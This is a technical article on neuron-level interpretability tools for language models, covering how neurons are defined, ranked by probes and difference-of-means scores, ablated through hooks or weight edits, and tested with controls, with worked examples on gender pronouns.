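# Neuron-level interpretability tools: ranking neurons, ablating them and testing the results

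## Neurons, rankings and interventions

Neuron-level interpretability tools are programs for studying a trained neural network one unit at a time. They score each unit, or neuron, for its importance to some task or concept, sort the neurons by that score, and let the user switch some of them off or rescale them while watching the network's output. Most of the work concerns language models, which take text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An early toolkit, *NeuroX* (2018), extracted the internal values of a trained model and ranked its neurons. Sorting matters because a model can have far more neurons than anyone could inspect by hand. Llama-3.1-8B, a medium-sized open model from Meta, has 458,752.

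Developers use neuron-level tools to trace an error to the parts of a model that produce it. Auditors, who examine a model on behalf of a regulator or customer, want to know whether it reaches acceptable answers for acceptable reasons. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal may depend on toxic content or merely on the mention of a demographic group, in which case it is much less likely to generalise safely. Fairness teams look for the neurons behind a stereotype in the hope of reducing their effect. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, list controlling bias among the uses of neuron analysis, along with shrinking models by removing neurons that contribute little. These uses are partly aspirations; Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025),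 in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include monitoring and auditing among the field's goals and judge that it still needs considerable progress on most of them.

### How a neuron acts on a model's output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that initially represents the token itself. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

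Neurons sit inside the MLP block. Leaving out some details such as normalisation, the block works like this:

```
x                               the residual stream at one token position
|
|   combine x with each neuron's input weights
v
a1, a2, ..., an                 the activations: one number per neuron
|
|   multiply each activation by that neuron's output vector
v
a1*v1 + a2*v2 + ... + an*vn     the output of the MLP block
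|
|   add to the stream
v
x + a1*v1 + ... + an*vn         the updated residual stream
```

Training fixes the output vectors v1 to vn, and only the activations change from one token to the next. Each neuron can therefore move the residual stream along only one line, and its activation sets how far. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studied this in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that scored highest under the layer's summed output did not score highest under any single neuron's output vector. Because many neurons contribute to the output together, it would be surprising if each had a large effect alone.

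In the older design that Geva and colleagues studied, the activation is f(x·k), where k is the neuron's vector of input weights and f sets negative values to zero. Llama, Gemma, OLMo and other recent models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors, the gate vector g and a second vector u. Their activation is Swish(x·g) × (x·u), where Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. This product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. The same neuron can therefore add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. A tool that ranks neurons by their average activation could miss such a neuron, because the positive and negative values cancel.

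A large activation also does not prove a large effect. Multiplying u by ten and dividing the neuron's output vector by ten makes the activation ten times larger but leaves the neuron's contribution to the stream unchanged for every input. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes this symmetry for the gated MLP blocks of Llama-style models. The effect depends just as much on the length of the output vector and on what later layers do with the result.

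### Three things that researchers call a neuron

In recent work on transformers, "neuron" most often means the unit in the diagram, one activation inside the MLP block. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but uses it for the value just before the down-projection, the matrix that holds the output vectors. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies the same definition to both language and vision transformers. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) defines a neuron through a column of the block's first weight matrix followed by the non-linear function, which picks out the same unit. From here on, "neuron" without a qualifier means this MLP activation.

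In older papers, "neuron" often means one dimension of the vector that a whole layer outputs, as in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). The survey by Sajjad and colleagues uses a broader definition that counts each output dimension of any component. This gives 768 neurons for each layer of BERT, a widely studied Google model from 2018, and 64 for each of its attention heads.

Other papers use "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) rank the rows of all the attention and MLP matrices together and state explicitly that they do not mean activation units. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) likewise extends the term to rows or columns of the attention matrices. The effect of setting a row to zero depends on the matrix. In either input matrix of a gated MLP block, it sets one MLP activation to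 zero, so ablating the row is equivalent to ablating the activation. In the down-projection, it removes one coordinate of the block's output, to which every activation in the block may contribute.

These differences affect results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that suffice for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They kept the highest-scoring units, set all the others to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. The sets of MLP activations that sufficed were about a hundredth of the size of the sets of MLP output dimensions that did. The researchers suggest this is because the MLP block applies its non-linear function to each activation separately, which gives each activation its own role in the computation,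 while nothing comparable singles out individual output dimensions.

The case against single dimensions of the residual stream is partly mathematical. Every block reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the stream's coordinates, adjust all the matrices to compensate, and get a model that computes the same function while its 305th dimension stands for something else. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) makes this argument and then shows that practice departs from it. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions reached unusually large values. The paper provisionally attributes this to Adam, the training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each coordinate. A ranking of residual-stream dimensions by size could therefore pick up a by-product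 of training. So a finding that 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions govern verb tense gives little reason to expect that 50 MLP neurons would do so.

### An example: "he" or "she" after a job title

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the opening "The nurse said that". The model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she". After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5% and 2.4%. The logit difference summarizes each pair in one number. It is the score for "he" minus the score for "she", which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and is about −2.0 for the nurse and +2.6 for the man.

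A neuron ranking for this behaviour is a list of the model's neurons, ordered by a score meant to measure how much each one matters to the choice of pronoun. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) formally defines a ranking as a permutation of the neurons, and an ideal ranking as one whose first k entries are, for every k, the most informative possible set of k neurons. No tool produces an ideal ranking. Finding the best set for even one value of k is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Scoring neurons one at a time is quick, but it can put two neurons with the same signal at the top, even though one adds no information to the other.

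After ranking the neurons, the user can intervene on them. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that doesn't depend on the input. Setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution to the residual stream. Setting it to the neuron's average activation keeps the average contribution and removes only the variation between texts. Scaling multiplies the activation by a chosen factor. A factor of 0.5 halves the neuron's contribution, 2 doubles it, −1 reverses it, and 0 is the same as zero ablation. Suppose that ablating the 20 top-ranked neurons moved the logit difference after "The nurse said that" from −2.0 to −0.5. The model would still favour "she", but by about 1.6 to 1 instead of about 7 to 1.

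### Carried, used, specific

It is tempting to conclude from such a result that the 20 neurons are "the gender neurons". That would run together three separate questions.

To test whether a neuron carries gender information, one can record its activation on many job titles and check whether the activation alone predicts which jobs the training text associates with women. This requires no intervention. But successful prediction is weak evidence about the model's behaviour because, as Vig and colleagues note, the information may be present by coincidence without the model using it.

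To test whether a model uses the information a neuron encodes, researchers change the neuron's activation and measure the change in the logit difference. Antverg and Belinkov tested both encoding and use in a multilingual version of BERT, for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender. The neurons that encoded an attribute overlapped with those the model relied on, but the two sets were not the same. The ranking method that usually did worse at prediction was the most effective at changing the output. A neuron can also affect the output without encoding the relevant information. For example, a neuron that pushed equally hard towards "she" on every input would carry no information about the job title, yet setting it to zero would shift the pronouns everywhere.

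An intervention should change only the intended behaviour. After a successful intervention on gender bias in job titles, "The man said that" should still lead to "he", and the model should write about other subjects as well as before. A model that had simply lost the distinction between the two pronouns would look unbiased if the test sentences were only about nurses and doctors. Antverg and Belinkov require that an intervention alter the prediction "with respect to that attribute only", and they measured whether it did. For example, an intervention on tense succeeds if it turns "makes" into "made", but not if it turns "makes" into "prepared". In one test on Spanish gender, they shifted the values of 50 top-ranked dimensions of an early layer. The model then got 49% of its predictions wrong. Errors of the intended kind made up 37% of all predictions, so about a quarter of the errors were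 of some other kind.

Specificity here always concerns the rest of the model's behaviour, but Eswar and colleagues call an effect "specific" if zeroing the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer does not produce it. This control rules out the possibility that any damage at the same depth would have had the same effect. It cannot show that the rest of the model's behaviour survived, so they test that separately.

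### Neurons with several meanings

Ablating a neuron may lack specificity, partly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Geva and colleagues had graduate students examine the 25 text fragments that most strongly activated each of 160 sampled neurons. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Some of those patterns may be variants of a single theme, so the average is only a rough guide to polysemanticity. If a neuron that favours "she" after "nurse" also helped with the vocabulary of ships, for example, ablating it would disturb both.

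The opposite problem is that one concept may be spread over many neurons. Mueller and colleagues observe that a tool can test neurons one by one without extra machinery, but that n neurons form 2^n possible subsets. They also observe that many interpretable features correspond to weighted mixtures of neurons, which usually take an additional trained component to find. The best-known such component is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. SAE features are the main alternative to neurons as a unit of analysis. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues for them on the grounds that neurons are too often polysemantic, but *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found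 only a small gap in interpretability.

### What access the tools require

None of this is possible through a chat window or a service that returns only text. To find out what a neuron carries, an analyst needs at least recorded activations and the texts that produced them. To find out whether the model uses a neuron, and whether an intervention is specific, the analyst must be able to run the model with altered values. The analyst can either attach a hook, a piece of code that intercepts an activation during the run and replaces it, or edit the weights. Eswar and colleagues edit the weights by setting rows to zero, which produces an ordinary model file that anyone can load and run without special software. Anyone can download an open model's weights and use either method. With a closed commercial model, an outside auditor or fairness team depends on the access the developer grants. An auditor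 who receives only recorded activations can rank neurons by what they carry but cannot check whether the model uses them.

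## How a neuron analysis tool is built

Some neuron analysis tools work only on a file of activations that a model produced earlier, while others change the model's computation as it runs. Both kinds may offer a function called "ablation", but only a change to the running model can alter the text it generates.

### One analysis from start to finish

Suppose an analyst wants to find the neurons behind an open model's choice between "he" and "she" after a job title. The analyst writes a few hundred prompts like "The nurse said that" and runs the model on them with hooks that copy out the activations. This produces a matrix with one row per token and one column per neuron. At two bytes per number, the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons take up about 0.9 megabytes per token, so a million tokens of text would fill more than 900 gigabytes. The analyst can save space by keeping only some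 layers or token positions.

Each row then needs a label, such as whether the word is a job that the training text associates with women. Labels usually belong to whole words, but many rows belong to pieces of words. BERT splits "Mauritians" into four pieces and GPT-2 splits it into four different ones, as Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani (2023) show in *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*. Their software lets the user keep the first piece's activation, the last piece's or the average of all the pieces. It can also create labels from a rule, such as marking every word that ends in "ing". Such rules are crude, because an analyst who wanted verb forms would also get "king" and "morning", and the ranking would partly reflect that mistake.

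The tool then scores and sorts the neurons, and the analyst takes the top 20, for example. The exact cut-off may mean little. One ranking function in NeuroX adds neurons in batches, and according to its documentation, the order within a batch is arbitrary. If the cut-off falls in the middle of a batch, the selection of neurons from that batch is arbitrary too.

All of this can happen on stored data. To intervene, the analyst has to run the model again with a hook that changes the chosen activations:

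```
chosen = {12: [40, 977], 15: [3051]}      # layer: neuron numbers
factor = 0.5

function scale_chosen(activations, layer):
    # one row per token position, one column per neuron
    changed = copy(activations)
    changed[all positions, chosen[layer]] *= factor
    return changed

before = model.run(prompt)

for layer in chosen:
    attach scale_chosen to the input of that layer's down-projection
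after = model.run(prompt)
remove the hooks

effect = logit_difference(after) - logit_difference(before)
```

The input of the down-projection is the list of MLP activations, so a hook there can ablate a neuron by changing its activation. Every later layer then works from the altered residual stream. The tool should remove the hook after the run, because a hook left in place would affect all later runs, including those meant to be unmodified.

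*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares outputs using the logit difference between the correct answer and one alternative, and reports the change as a share of the original difference. The researchers also count how often the preferred answer flips, excluding exact ties. Ties are frequent in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily, so counting them would add some flips caused only by rounding.

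Finally, the tool displays the result. NeuroX colours each word of a text by a neuron's activation and lists the words that activate the neuron most. For neuron 624 in layer 9 of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the list begins "supplied, deposited, supervised", which suggests that the neuron responds to past-tense verbs. A single list can mislead for gated neurons, which multiply two factors, so *GLUScope*, an open-source viewer, shows separate examples for each of the four combinations of the factors' signs.

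### NeuroX and the two meanings of "ablation"

The 2018 version of NeuroX was a graphical program for studying translation models. The screen showed a sentence, its translation and a ranked list of neurons. The user could select neurons, ablate them in the model itself or set them to other values, and see how the translation and the model's overall score changed. Its developers suggested finding the neurons responsible for gender and changing their values to get the desired gender in the translation.

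Dalvi and colleagues later redesigned NeuroX as a Python library. They say the old program worked with only one translation library, while the new version supports every transformer in Hugging Face's *transformers*, the standard collection of open model code. The new version has separate modules for preparing data, ranking neurons and evaluating the rankings. Most of the ranking methods measure how closely activations track a label. The methods use the same set of commands, so a user can swap one for another.

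In the new library, ablation acts on something else. The NeuroX source code for the ablation module contains functions that take a matrix of stored activations, with tokens as rows and neurons as columns, and return another matrix. One function copies the matrix and sets the chosen columns to zero. Others delete columns or keep only some of them. None takes a model as an argument. The user passes the altered matrix to a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the labels from the activations:

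```
NeuroX library:   text -> model -> stored activations
                                   -> set columns to zero -> probe -> label

Live ablation:    text -> early layers -> set activations to zero
                                   -> later layers -> next token
```

A user can draw the wrong conclusion about a model by zeroing neurons only in the saved activations given to a probe, rather than ablating them in the running model. For example, a probe might predict from GPT-2's activations whether a job is stereotypically female, and its accuracy might fall from 90% to 60% when the user zeroes 20 columns. The probe evidently relied on those columns, but GPT-2 never ran again, so the result doesn't show which pronouns it would have produced without those neurons. Conversely, if other neurons carry the same information, the probe's accuracy may hardly change, even though ablating the 20 neurons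 in the running model would shift its pronouns.

The documentation makes this confusion easy. The NeuroX package page advertises ablation analysis that removes or zeroes neurons "to determine their function and importance". Dalvi and colleagues more precisely describe ablation as a way to evaluate a ranking with a trained probe, and they acknowledge that most of the ranking methods are based on correlation and may not reflect the knowledge the model uses. A quick check for any tool is to see what its ablation function takes as input. If it takes only a matrix, it cannot change the model's output.

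An analyst can still test a NeuroX ranking in a live model with other software, but has to intervene on the same units. For Hugging Face models, the library reads the output of each layer by default, so its neurons are dimensions of the residual stream. Column 305 is therefore not MLP neuron 305, and a hook on the down-projection would change an unrelated unit. The library also has a general extractor for reading other components.

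ConceptTracer (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a newer tool, also works on recordings. Its interactive dashboard relates neurons to concepts the user has defined in advance. It gives each neuron-concept pair two scores. Saliency, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the mutual information between the neuron's activations and the concept's labels, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of the neuron's saliencies for all the concepts. The user can view the scores for the whole network, a layer, a single neuron or a single concept.

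The tool was tested on TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, using emergency-department records with diagnoses as the concepts. Each neuron was one of the 192 dimensions of a vector taken from one of 24 layers. To rule out chance associations, the tool shuffles the records' labels many times and checks how often the shuffled data gives scores at least as high as the original data. Fewer than 1% of the neurons passed this test for both scores.

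Selectivity also depends on which concepts the user includes. A neuron with a saliency of 0.2 for heart failure and 0.05 for each of four other diagnoses has a selectivity of 0.5 for heart failure. Adding twelve more diagnoses at 0.05 lowers that to 0.2, although the neuron has not changed. Knauer and colleagues saw this effect in their results, where the 24 broad diagnostic categories had higher selectivity than the hundreds of narrower ones. ConceptTracer has no live ablation, but its developers mention reducing the influence of bias-related neurons as future work.

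### Tools that change the running model

Most live interventions use a general hook library such as TransformerLens, which has one command that runs a model and stores its activations, and another that runs it with the user's own functions attached at named points. Until recently, TransformerLens rewrote every supported model in its own code, which delayed support for new models and introduced bugs wherever the rewritten version differed from the original. The new version keeps the original Hugging Face model and attaches uniform hook points to it, as the library's main maintainer explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026).

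Earlier versions merged the normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices and centred some weights around zero by default, but version 3 does this only on request. Both steps preserve the model's predictions, but centring changes the values in the residual stream, so a ranking of residual-stream dimensions from an older version may not match a new one. MLP activations should be unaffected apart from rounding. Merging the normalisation weights into the next matrix leaves the product the same, and centring doesn't affect the neurons because LayerNorm, the normalisation step in models such as GPT-2, subtracts the mean anyway.

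*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes another library, NNsight, which works with PyTorch models in general. The user writes ordinary PyTorch statements inside a block of code, and the library inserts them into the model's computation. In the paper's example, a few lines set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B to 5, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". The same code can run on NDIF, a remote service that hosts large open models, so analysts can intervene on these models without having the hardware to run them.

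These libraries identify a neuron by its layer and number, which means little to a newcomer. Monitor, an interface from the independent research lab Transluce (2024), lets people observe and steer a language model using descriptions of its neurons written by other language models. In his talk *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt called the process cheap, since it uses only open models with 8 billion parameters. The descriptions make neurons much easier to find, but if they are wrong, an intervention may mislead even when it changes exactly the neurons the user selected.

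Hook libraries also leave much of the experiment to the user. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *CircuitKIT* that neither TransformerLens nor NNsight has a standard format for tasks, a set of evaluations or a common way to apply the results. Researchers write separate code for each paper instead, which makes results hard to compare. CircuitKIT, which runs on top of TransformerLens, saves each analysis as a record of the model, task, scoring method, settings and scores. Its evaluation and editing modules read that record, so a user can change the scoring method without rewriting the rest.

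NeuronScope is a much smaller program built on TransformerLens. It runs from the command line or as a tool for AI agents. One command ranks attention heads and neurons, sets each of the top-ranked ones to zero in turn, and measures the change in the prediction. The output includes a description of this method and a warning that it misses interactions between components. Including the warning there is sensible because a script or an agent may use the results without the manual. Another command lists the neurons with the largest activations, which is weak evidence of their effect.

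### Choices that change the result

Two tools can analyse the same model and disagree because their designers made different choices, often in the default settings. One such choice is the unit, and another, which is easier to overlook, is the token positions. The NNsight example changes its three neurons at every position in the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* intervenes only at the last token, where the model begins its answer. This leaves the processing of earlier words intact, but an analyst would miss a neuron that acts at "nurse", two tokens before the end of "The nurse said that".

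When generating text, models usually save time by processing only the newest token at each step and reusing stored results for the rest. A hook on "the last position" will then act on every generated token unless the programmer switches it off after the prompt. Leaving it on may produce very different text from switching it off.

A tool can rank neurons from different layers in one list for the whole model or take a fixed number from each layer. A single list lets important layers contribute more neurons, but some layers may dominate it only because their scores are generally higher. When NeuronScope ranks GPT-2's neurons by activation on a prompt about the capital of Japan, the top five all come from the last three of the model's twelve layers. Those layers may matter most for the answer "Tokyo", or their activations may simply be larger on any text. Taking a fixed number from each layer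 avoids this problem of scale but includes neurons from layers that contribute nothing. In NeuroX, a "global" ranking covers all the labels in a task and a "local" ranking covers one label, so the terms don't refer to layers.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) puts the neurons from all layers in a single list by giving each one the index l × d + j, where l is the layer, d is the number of neurons per layer and j is the neuron's number within its layer. In Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, neuron 394 of layer 16 has index 229,770. If one program counts layers from zero and another from one, the intervention changes a neuron in the wrong layer without raising an error. The researchers wrote automatic tests for this numbering and also checked that the intervention changed at least some of the generated tokens, which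 catches a hook that never ran.

The value that replaces an ablated neuron's activation is another default that users may not notice. Depending on the tool, it can be zero, an average or the activation from another prompt. Seth and colleagues report that using a different value can change which of two methods for finding important components appears better.

#### Temporary hooks and edited weights

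A hook works only while it is attached, so it suits experiments. For lasting use, changing the weights may be more convenient. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by 0.5 has the same effect as halving its activation at every position, and setting the vector to zero is equivalent to zero ablation. To fix the activation at its average m, the user replaces the output vector v with zeros and adds the constant vector m × v to the block's output. Llama's MLP blocks normally have no place for such a constant, so the model's code would also have to change. An intervention on the last prompt token alone cannot become a simple weight edit, because the same weights apply at every position.

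NNsight's edit function creates a version of the model in which the intervention applies to every run, while leaving the original unchanged. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes another permanent method, in which developers retrain only the weights of selected neurons. Retraining can produce changes that multiplying by a fixed factor cannot, but it needs training data and a training objective, and the neurons may end up with different functions.

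Weight edits are also harder to support across models than hooks. CircuitKIT can attach hooks to any model that TransformerLens loads, because the hook points have standard names. To edit weights, it needs a hand-written entry for each model family that identifies the weight matrices. Users can then run standard benchmarks on the saved, edited model to check for unwanted side effects.

#### Single neurons, groups and controls

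Ablating neurons one at a time measures each neuron's effect separately but takes one extra run per neuron. Testing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B this way would take 458,752 runs per prompt. NeuronScope reduces the number of runs by ablating only the candidates that its first ranking selects, so it never tests a neuron that the ranking missed. Single ablations can also miss a pair of neurons with the same function, since either one can compensate when the other is ablated.

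Ablating a group of neurons takes one run and captures their combined effects, but does not show which neurons mattered. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) changes two groups at once. To improve performance on a task, the researchers double the activations of neurons that seem to help and zero out the activations of those that seem to hinder. If performance rises, they would still need to test each change separately to know which one was responsible.

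For any group of neurons, the user needs to know whether other neurons would have had the same effect. The NNsight example alone does not show whether setting three arbitrary neurons to 5 would also have produced "lie". Few tools run this comparison automatically. NeuroX has a function that picks random neurons, but it includes each one independently with a fixed probability. The random set can therefore differ from the selected set in size and in how it is distributed across layers, and the user has to correct for both.

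*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* has a better design. Like Eswar and colleagues, the researchers match the random neurons to the selected set layer by layer, but they first exclude the 50,000 highest-ranked neurons in the model. This keeps likely candidates out of the control, but it also makes the control somewhat easier to beat than a random sample of all neurons, because the remaining neurons are ranked lower. A tool could report comparisons with both kinds of control.

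### Which tools are still maintained

The main hook libraries are in active development. The table lists their status and what each can change. The release dates for TransformerLens and NNsight come from a comparison NeuronScope's developer made on 3 August 2026.

| Tool | What the user can change | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroX library | Stored activations given to a probe | Package 1.0.9, built with Python 3.6 |
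| ConceptTracer | Nothing; analysis of recordings only | New in 2026 |
| TransformerLens | Activations in the running model | Version 3.6.0, released 28 July |
| NNsight | Activations in the running model, for one run or persistently | Version 0.7.0, released 5 May; code updated 30 July |
| Monitor | Activations in the running model | Code public since 2024; current maintenance unclear |
| CircuitKIT | Activations and saved weights | New in 2026 |
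| NeuronScope | Activations in the running model, zero ablation only | New and little used |

Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring and steering models, is also active. It had mainly covered features from sparse autoencoders, but in November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

NeuroX needs the most caution. Python 3.6 has received no security fixes since 2021, and the package page still lists control tasks, which check whether a probe merely memorises its training data, as a planned feature. Dalvi and colleagues described this feature in 2023 as finished, so the standard installation command may install an older version than the one in their paper. Users who need the newer functions can compare the installed version with the code in the project's repository.

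## Ranking neurons by the information they encode

One way to rank neurons is by how closely their recorded activations track labels such as "past" or "present". This method doesn't use the model's output, unlike gradient-based scores, which estimate how much each neuron affects that output.

Most of these methods use a probe, or probing classifier, which predicts the labels from the activations. Researchers originally used probes to show that a whole layer contained some kind of information, such as each word's part of speech. To rank neurons, they also identify which ones the probe depends on. In the older studies, the neurons are again dimensions of a layer's output vector.

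### The weights of a linear probe

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* trained linear probes on translation models and language models built from LSTMs, a design that predates the transformer. A linear probe has one weight per neuron for each label:

```
score(label) = w1*a1 + w2*a2 + ... + wn*an
P(label)     = exp(score(label)) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

loss = - sum of log P(correct label)
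       + λ1 * (sum of |w|)  +  λ2 * (sum of w²)
```

Training minimizes the loss. The λ1 penalty, known as L1 or lasso, pushes many weights to exactly zero. If several neurons carry the same signal, it tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. The λ2 penalty, known as L2 or ridge, spreads the weight across such neurons instead. The paper used both penalties, which is called the elastic net.

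For a single label, the algorithm sorts neurons by the absolute value of their weights. For all labels together, it starts with the top neurons that make up a small percentage of each label's total weight, then raises the percentage in steps and appends the newly included neurons. Antverg and Belinkov noticed that this gives every label an equal share of the ranking, even if one label depends on ten neurons and another on two. They instead ranked neurons by their absolute weights averaged over the labels.

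### Greedy selection with a Gaussian probe

A large weight is an unreliable sign that a neuron is important. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out that weights also depend on the penalties on large weights, on correlations between neurons and on how much each neuron varies. For example, a neuron with activations ten times smaller than another's needs a weight ten times larger to contribute as much, which the penalties discourage.

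They preferred to choose neurons by the probe's performance. A greedy search finds the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, each candidate set needs its own training run, so choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions would take more than 37,000 runs. A Gaussian probe needs only one. For each label v, it describes the activations by their mean vector μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the neurons vary together, and then applies Bayes' rule:

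```
p(a | v) = Normal(a; μ_v, Σ_v)
p(v | a) = p(v) * p(a | v) / (sum over all labels u of p(u) * p(a | u))

chosen = []
repeat 50 times:
    for each neuron n not yet chosen:
        value(n) = sum of log p(correct label | activations of chosen and n)
                   # on words kept out of training
    append the neuron with the highest value to chosen
```

The probe for a smaller set of neurons comes from deleting all other neurons' entries from μ and Σ. The method ranks neurons in the order it selects them. A neuron that duplicates one already chosen adds little information, so it usually ranks lower than it would if the method scored each neuron alone.

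Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to 36 languages. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, about 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough on average to capture most of the available information about a grammatical attribute. For English, two dimensions largely separated past from present tense. The method's weakness is that it assumes activations follow a bell curve. Where they don't, the probe wrongly estimates how useful a neuron is, and its estimates can get worse as it adds neurons. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) avoids the retraining in another way, using a single set of probe parameters that works for any combination of neurons.

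### The difference of means

Antverg and Belinkov proposed a much simpler ranking, which they called "probeless". It scores each neuron by the absolute difference between its average activations under two labels. With more than two labels, it adds up the differences over all pairs.

Here is the calculation for three invented neurons and four job titles, two of them stereotypically female and two stereotypically male:

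| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (female) | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| librarian (female) | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| carpenter (male) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
| mechanic (male) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Mean, female | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Mean, male | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Absolute difference | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The ranking is C, A, B. C comes first because its activations are large, but it is the worst of the three at telling the groups apart, since its value for "nurse" lies between its values for the two male jobs. B separates the groups perfectly and still comes last. Dividing each difference by the neuron's typical spread within a group (the pooled standard deviation) gives about 4.2 for A, 3.0 for B and 0.6 for C, which changes the order to A, B, C. The probeless method leaves out this division, and the omission affects its results.

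### Zeroing neurons from the top and from the bottom

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* checked the linear ranking in two ways. In one test, the researchers kept only the top or bottom neurons, set all the others to zero and ran the already trained probe again. In the other, they trained a new probe on the kept neurons alone. These are the accuracies for English parts of speech, with activations from a translation model:

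| Neurons kept | Others set to zero, same probe | New probe on the kept neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The zeroing test is close to circular, because the bottom neurons are the ones to which the probe gave the smallest weights, and it was bound to do badly using only those neurons. Retraining the probe is a fairer test, and it shrinks the gap between the top and bottom 10% of neurons from 54 points to 8.5. Even the bottom tenth contains a good deal of information about parts of speech. The gap after retraining varied between models. For German parts of speech in a language model, the top neurons scored 87.2% and the bottom neurons 41.7%.

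Both tests changed only the probe's input. The researchers also zeroed neurons inside the translation model. Zeroing them in order of the part-of-speech ranking did less damage than using a ranking built without labels, which favoured neurons with close counterparts in separately trained copies of the model. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in the label-free ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. The smaller effect of the part-of-speech neurons isn't surprising, because translation requires much more than grammar.

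### What a probe learns by itself

The probe in the table scores 93.5%, only 1.9 points more than the 91.6% from guessing each word's most common part of speech without looking at the sentence. A probe that only stored each word's usual tag would therefore score almost as well.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one each time the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A model's activations can't contain these invented tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A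 probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate, but the second result says far less about ELMo. (ConceptTracer's "selectivity" is a different quantity, a neuron's preference for one concept over others.)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but criticises this control task as rather trivial and unlike language, because each word always has the same tag. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb. Researchers can choose controls that fit their own data better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead it to a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well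 from a state's position alone. For their control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in their main analysis beat it.

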